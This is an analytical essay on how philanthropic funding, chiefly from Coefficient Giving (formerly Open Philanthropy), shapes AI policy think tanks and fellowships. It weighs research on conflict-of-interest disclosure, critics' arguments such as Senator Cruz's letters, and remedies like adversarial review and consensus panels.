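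Other results suggest that readers correct for funding only crudely. The small difference between the effects of $10,000 and $1 million means that readers would lose almost as much trust in a think tank over a trivial gift as over full funding from one donor. RAND, which gets a few percent of its revenue from Open Philanthropy, might lose nearly as much trust by disclosing that funding as CSET, which has depended on Open Philanthropy.

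Readers also judge conflicts of interest less harshly in people like themselves. When a finance researcher had taken $1 million from a trading firm, trust fell by 36 percent among economists who study industries and by 15 percent among financial economists. In an example about a supermarket merger, the economists who study industries were more forgiving. The researchers suspect that people excuse conflicts in close colleagues that would worry them in others, though each group may instead know which conflicts in its own field are harmless. This could matter for AI policy, where the officials best able to judge a think tank's work have often worked at one.

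Disclosure can also affect the person who discloses. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reviews a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues in which disclosing a conflict of interest made its effects worse. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the client. In Deck and Tracy's own experiment, advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had an incentive to overstate the value of one jar. Deck and Tracy concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients and have a reputation to keep. Reputation can restrain advisers in that setting because someone eventually counts the coins. An official who gets bad advice about a catastrophe that may or may not come in ten years would find out too late to switch advisers.

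The evidence on disclosure from American medicine is mixed. In states that made drug companies' payments to doctors public, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, including cheap generics as well as the branded versions that companies promote. If disclosure had only removed the companies' influence, prescriptions of generics should have stayed level or risen, so part of the effect looks like doctors becoming more cautious about prescribing in general.

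Uneven disclosure creates a further problem. Of the 50 leading American think tanks, 18 reveal nothing about their funders, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025). If readers trust a report less when they see a donor's name on it, think tanks that disclose their funders are at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is smaller if readers suspect a conflict when no donor is named. Some may, since only 2 percent of the economists in Barrios's survey thought that their colleagues disclosed conflicts properly.

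Funding may not be the main issue for most of the public. Transparify's *Citizens Demand Think Tank Transparency, Too* reports a 2018 survey in which a fifth of Americans trusted think tanks and 56 percent did not know whether to. On Think Tanks' *Stop complaining about the trust deficit* (2026) describes a survey of 900 households in El Salvador, which found that many people distrusted research organizations because they had never heard of them. Congressional staff are familiar with think tanks, and the staffer who told Kirshenbaum that nobody would fund one without an agenda was already discounting their work for that reason.

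### Foundations with nothing to sell

Unlike a drug company, Coefficient Giving has no product that would sell better if a report reached a particular conclusion. A funder that spends heavily on preventing AI disasters also has some reason to want the truth about them, because a mistaken report would lead it to waste money.

It does have a worldview, though, and the Anthropic shares that Dustin Moskovitz moved to his charity are a financial stake. The closest comparisons that researchers have measured involve public institutions. Central banks don't sell quantitative easing, yet papers by their staff were more favorable to it than other papers were. Asatryan and colleagues found in 2020 that government-funded studies reported larger benefits from government spending. According to Barrios and colleagues, the central bank study and this one are the only two economics papers that measure such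 effects in published research. Both suggest that an institution can tilt research without a profit motive. The cause could be either funding or selection, since people who believe in a policy are more likely to work for the institution that runs it.

Foundations are more likely to influence findings through their choice of whom to fund. Their staff look for people who take a problem seriously, and people who take AI risk seriously tend to think that governments should act on it. Relying on a few foundations also leaves a field vulnerable when one withdraws. The MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations in nuclear policy, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding the subject, which left analysts relying more on governments and arms makers. More donors would help, but On Think Tanks' *The price of independence* reports Pelopidas's warning that a long list of donors can obscure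 conflicts of interest.

Readers probably discount a foundation's worldview less than a company's money. In Barrios's survey, political conflicts reduced readers' trust in an author by 17 percent, and financial conflicts reduced it by 27 percent. Respondents also read a description of which way each conflict pointed. A congressional aide learns very little from the words "Funded by Coefficient Giving." Even an aide who knows about the Anthropic shares can't be sure which way to correct, since strict rules might burden Anthropic or might burden its smaller rivals more.

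There is almost no direct evidence on these questions. None of these studies compared the conclusions of AI policy analysts before and after a philanthropic grant, or tested how officials react to Coefficient's name. Researchers could study the effect of grants on conclusions if Coefficient let them follow the applicants it narrowly rejected as well as those it funded. If both groups held similar views when they applied, but only the funded applicants' reports later moved toward Coefficient's position, the money would be the most likely reason. If the groups' views stayed similar but the rejected applicants stopped publishing, that would be a selection effect, in which funding influences who keeps publishing rather than what they conclude.

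## The dispute over whether these brokers are neutral

Hardly anyone has tested what foundation money does to AI policy research, but people have argued about it in public since 2023. The critics come from both left and right and agree on little else. Put together, their articles, letters and papers make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brokers depend on a funder with a financial stake in AI or a settled view of its dangers.
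2. That dependence affects which questions and which people get support.
3. Officials can't easily correct for it.
4. So the advice officials receive is not neutral.

These brokers could fail to be neutral even if every report they wrote were accurate. A senator who hears ten accurate briefings on AI and biological weapons, but none on software that unfairly rejects job applicants, has heard a slanted selection.

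### The Horizon fellows

On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Much of the article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows.

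Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, RAND and CSET.

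Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He compared the program to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly separate foundation.

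Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program has no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. So the funder at first sought people interested in its subject, which is a weaker filter than requiring them to agree with its views.

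Politico had much better evidence of where the fellows worked than of what influence they had. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee had liked its fellow enough to hire them full time.

### Senator Cruz's letters

Nine months later, on July 1, 2024, the senior Republican on that committee, Ted Cruz, cited Bordelon's article in letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. President Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House said the agencies had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work.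 Cruz suspected that outsiders on secondment had done the rest of the work.

That inference is weak, since agencies can also give new work to existing staff. Cruz went further in the letter to the National Science Foundation, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), naming Dustin Moskovitz as paying fellows' salaries and concluding that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". Moskovitz is a philanthropist who had invested in one AI company. Cruz still needed to show that this made the fellows agents of the industry.

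But Cruz had found a real gap in the records. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders have no complete list of them. The science foundation alone had requested funding for 1,630 such positions across all subjects. Cruz reasonably asked each agency for names, duties and written agreements.

After a September letter about RAND's role in drafting the executive order, Cruz turned to GovAI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), the senator asked the Justice Department whether the British center should have registered as a foreign agent. GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum, met officials in Washington and organized a San Francisco conference with Britain's AI Safety Institute. American law requires people who do political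 work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. The joint conference and some research collaborations show that GovAI and the British government work together, but not that the government directs or finances GovAI. Cruz also treated GovAI itself as the foreign principal, which makes the legal case easier but does not show who influences GovAI.

Cruz complained that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Critics in Politico complained that the same circle of organizations cared too little about such problems.

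### Distant and present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on speculative dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would pay attention to AI only once, so if other concerns displaced present harms in 2023, lawmakers might never address them.

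In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined where the concern with catastrophe comes from. They studied online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities hold together a single epistemic community built on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live far in the future; and the idea of existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. They describe an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and then notices that the same community is advising governments.

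Ahmed and colleagues give a convincing account of how people come to share a view. Their analysis can't show that the community they studied took money or attention from anyone else, because they deliberately left out the researchers who study present harms, often called the AI ethics community.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares two imagined research communities, one that tries to reduce every kind of harm from AI and one that counts only catastrophes as safety problems. The second automatically gives low priority to some useful projects and consults fewer kinds of expert, so it should reduce harm less effectively. People who expect a catastrophe would answer that it could outweigh all other harms combined, and that a community choosing projects purely on merit would then choose much the same ones. Whether the narrow focus is a mistake therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is,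 which the two sides already dispute.

Counts of papers don't support the simplest version of the complaint. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that only 28 of 2,182 AI safety papers, or 1.3 percent, dealt with catastrophic risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, also found that safety research covers a wide range of risks. But *Whose Safety?* faults the field over present harms, because none of the 2,182 papers named Black communities. The 1.3 percent probably understates how much of the work is motivated by catastrophic risk, because abstracts usually describe what a model does. Someone who studies how to bypass a model's safeguards may be worried about pandemics without writing so. Both studies looked at research papers, and nobody has done a similar count for think tank briefings.

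Work on AI's present harms has had wealthy backers too. Cruz's July letter also attacked Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for funding positions in a White House office that was working on algorithmic discrimination. In October 2025, ten foundations announced a coalition called Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years for subjects such as democracy, education and labor. The coalition would therefore spend about $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy spends roughly $125 million a year on AI safety, based on the newsletter writer bradleclerc's estimate in *Closing the Gap* that the full $500 million is about four times that amount. If those figures are right, the two sides are fairly evenly funded now, though they were not in 2023.

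### The 2026 round

By late 2025 the argument had become part of a fight between the Trump administration and Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The *Washington Examiner* published its documents on Ben Buchanan's secondment in April 2026.

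Three more attacks came within about a week in September 2026, when public worry about AI was rising. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the *Examiner*, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) compared safety evaluators to the people who policed misinformation on social media, and called them "ostensibly neutral experts". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's supporters to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

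Some of this evidence was poor. "Backed by allies" can mean anything from controlling an organization to sharing one donor with it. The Foundation for Freedom Online criticized METR, a group that tests AI models, over its chief executive's support for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are sound. The Bull Moose Project put the spending of a donor network centered on Coefficient at $5.9 billion. The *New York Post* used the figure in a story about AI doomers, and the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the story deceptive. Coefficient also funds global health and animal welfare. Open Philanthropy's total funding for CSET amounts to less than 2 percent of $5.9 billion.

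Josh Marshall, who founded the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, came to the subject with fewer commitments. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published there on October 6, he observed that rationalists (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruists and longtermists were everywhere among both the people building AI and the people raising the alarm. A friend objected that odd language doesn't make the risks unreal. Marshall agreed, and two days later he wrote in *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* that if this group wasn't reliable, "I'm not clear who the reliable narrators are".

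The friend had recommended a RAND report. Marshall found much of it hard to follow but thought its proposals were sensible, especially the idea of giving decisions to institutions that answer to the public. Marshall mentioned RAND's closeness to the government and the military when introducing it. RAND's AI work has also received tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the circle Marshall was trying to get outside. An experienced journalist looking for an independent source was sent to one with the same funder, and the same could easily happen to a busy official.

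### The funder's stake and worldview

The critics' first premise combines two claims, and the one about a financial stake is weaker. There were certainly ties to Anthropic. When Politico's article appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, who had recommended many of the grants to CSET and RAND, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, had just joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. Moskovitz held Anthropic shares, which later went to charity.

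It is unclear which way these ties would push anyone. Raji argued that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that it would burden only companies with vast resources and so help smaller rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", so if the network was working for Anthropic, it was promoting a policy the company said it didn't want.

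Some of the advice also goes against the funder's financial interest in Anthropic. The reporting rules that RAND witnesses proposed in 2023 applied to the company, and so would their proposal for outside reviews that could hold back a model. When the government used a similar power in June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models. This doesn't fully rule out self-interest on the funder's part, because a rule can cost a company money now and still keep competitors out later. But anyone who argues that the brokers serve Anthropic's shareholders has to explain why they gave so much advice that could hurt the company.

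The worldview is much easier to establish, because people at the foundation have described it. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". He added that he is more agnostic once he takes account of what other thoughtful people believe. Evidence that AI is less dangerous than feared would be awkward advice for a funder with this view. The clearest example is RAND's finding that 2023 models did not help people plan biological attacks.

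These organizations also vary widely in how much they depend on their funders. CSET could hardly have existed without Open Philanthropy. RAND could carry on without the gifts it receives, though its work on AGI would suffer.

### Who and what the money supports

The usual reply to the second premise is that funders back people who already hold these views. The Washington Examiner conceded in its article on Buchanan that ties to a think tank don't mean its donors dictate anyone's opinions. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees don't share its concerns about catastrophe. CSET claimed complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and RAND said that strict guidelines keep funders from influencing its analysis.

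This is a good defense against the charge that funders buy opinions, but it doesn't rebut the premise, which is about who gets support. It comes close to admitting that premise, since funders can tilt a field just by choosing whom to support. Analysts with strong, sincere views aren't neutral, whoever pays them, and the money affects how many of them there are and how often officials hear from them.

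Evidence that funding is selective comes from the funder's side. Around the end of 2024, lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures, which pays for most of the grants, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He thought this mattered little in practice because his team recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars available but too few promising proposals to fund.

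A commenter answered that people don't start organizations in an area that the largest funder has avoided, so the funder is partly responsible for the shortage of proposals. Both may be right, but neither can prove it, because nobody can count organizations that were never started. Muehlhauser also posted a list of staff and grantees who had criticized AI companies. He corrected it after readers found that it included journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The rest of the list is still decent evidence that grantees can criticize Anthropic and its rivals, but it provides no evidence on whether they can express doubt about AI risk.

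Selection also starts long before anyone applies for a grant. Ahmed's student, for example, had already chosen a career on the community's advice. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace how the field's donors, thinkers and companies developed closely together, and cite a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that these researchers avoided academia's faults by building their own institutions but may have lost some of its strengths. If so, a foundation that wanted to fund dissenters would have trouble finding any who knew the subject well.

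### What officials can see

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several members of a policy network funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it. He also wrote that it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND told Politico that the plan wasn't final. That is plausible, and people in Washington often circulate drafts. But the staffers had seen a RAND scientist's proposal that RAND hadn't reviewed and the public couldn't examine.

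Horizon listed the fellows on its website, and the senators' offices knew who worked for them. Buchanan said he had followed the ethics rules and pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. These are good answers to a charge of corruption.

Ethics rules mainly cover financial interests, though, and do little to address a fellow's worldview. Supervision is limited in a similar way, because a senior aide can correct what a fellow writes but is unlikely to notice a subject the fellow never raises. Officials can probably correct for a slanted memo, especially if an industry lobbyist complains about it. They have much more trouble correcting for questions nobody asked, so the third premise is strongest where the second one is.

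### Other payers

Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that officials should discount these brokers more than other sources. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). That was about 23 times the money for Horizon's first fellows, though the comparison somewhat overstates the difference because the companies also lobbied on taxes, antitrust and other issues. Government funders have interests too. The Foundation for Freedom Online criticizes RAND for getting more than half its money from the federal government, so RAND's critics now object to both its private and its public funding.

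Everyone has interests, brokers included, so it makes sense to judge a broker by what officials would hear without it. Zwetsloot argued that offices need technical staff "in no small part to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying", and said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Without philanthropy, companies would supply most of the evidence on AI risk, because they have the models, the data and the highest salaries. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts companies' safety papers by approach and considers which approaches the companies are likely to pursue, partly to show other funders what research companies may leave undone.

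This is the defenders' best argument, but it depends on philanthropic money being separate from the companies, and that is becoming less true. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that an AI company's employees could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity. If much of that money reaches think tanks, philanthropic funding will be less independent of industry, whatever the donors intend.

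### Remedies

Disclosure responds to the premise that officials can't correct for the influence of funding. The cheapest version would require agencies to publish every secondment, including the employer, the duties and whoever ultimately pays. Congress could require this with little added work beyond paperwork, though junior staff would find their names in partisan press releases. Disclosure shows officials who paid but not which way to adjust, and it somewhat reduces trust in the think tanks that comply.

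Having several funders would make a think tank less dependent on any one of them, and would address selection if the funders disagree. Four donors who all recruit from the same forums would give it more security but hardly more variety. The drawbacks are that staff would spend time raising money and might be tempted to publish only what offends none of the donors. Humanity AI's foundations and Coefficient have such different priorities that an organization funded by both might study a real mix of questions, if either would agree to it.

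Written limits on funder control counter the crudest form of the first premise, that the donor decides what the report concludes. RAND, CSET and CNAS already say they have such limits, so the remaining step is to publish the actual terms. Doing so would have little downside beyond losing the occasional donor who wanted more control. These limits don't affect how donors choose what to fund.

Review by opponents before publication addresses selection more directly, because someone who dislikes a report's assumptions is well placed to notice what it left out. Such review is rare even in technical work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. With ten papers and one person judging them, the true share that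 cite such a test could be as high as 28 percent.

A think tank that proposes licensing might ask an opponent, such as an open-source developer or a researcher on algorithmic bias, to review the draft. The review would delay the proposal, possibly until it was too late for the bill, and the opponent could leak the draft or stall on purpose. The think tank could remove most of the danger by giving the opponent two weeks and a signed page for objections at the back of the report, but no veto. This would also help officials, who would get the best objection along with the proposal.

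Public money replaces dependence on a foundation with dependence on politicians. Government funding for the field may have overtaken philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, but the dispute has continued. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that a House committee warned the National Institute of Standards and Technology about a planned AI safety grant in late 2023, while RAND was starting a partnership with the agency. Senator Ted Cruz later investigated the Future of Privacy Forum over its use of federal grants to promote state AI laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. Public funders also tend to support work on questions that already interest officials, whereas RAND has used gifts to study questions that don't interest them yet.

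A scientific consensus body would answer both the second and third premises by choosing experts openly and giving officials one statement to compare with any think tank's claims. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that the largest AI research conference take on this role, using methods from the UN's climate panel. Governments and organizations nominate the panel's authors, and a bureau selects them for expertise and balance. The authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than voting, and they report any remaining disagreement in standardized terms for likelihood. The International Scientific Report on AI, written by 96 experts, already summarizes evidence but does not try to build agreement.

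NeurIPS also has a funding problem, because it relies heavily on the AI industry for money, attendance and leaders. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, and think tanks say the same about their donors. Producing consensus reports is also slow. The climate panel has produced six full assessments in 37 years, while a finding about AI models can be out of date within a year. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the feared harms would appear only in the future. Experts may therefore have little to agree on except how worried to be. A consensus report also would not include draft options for a bill, so think tanks would still write those, with whatever funding they had.
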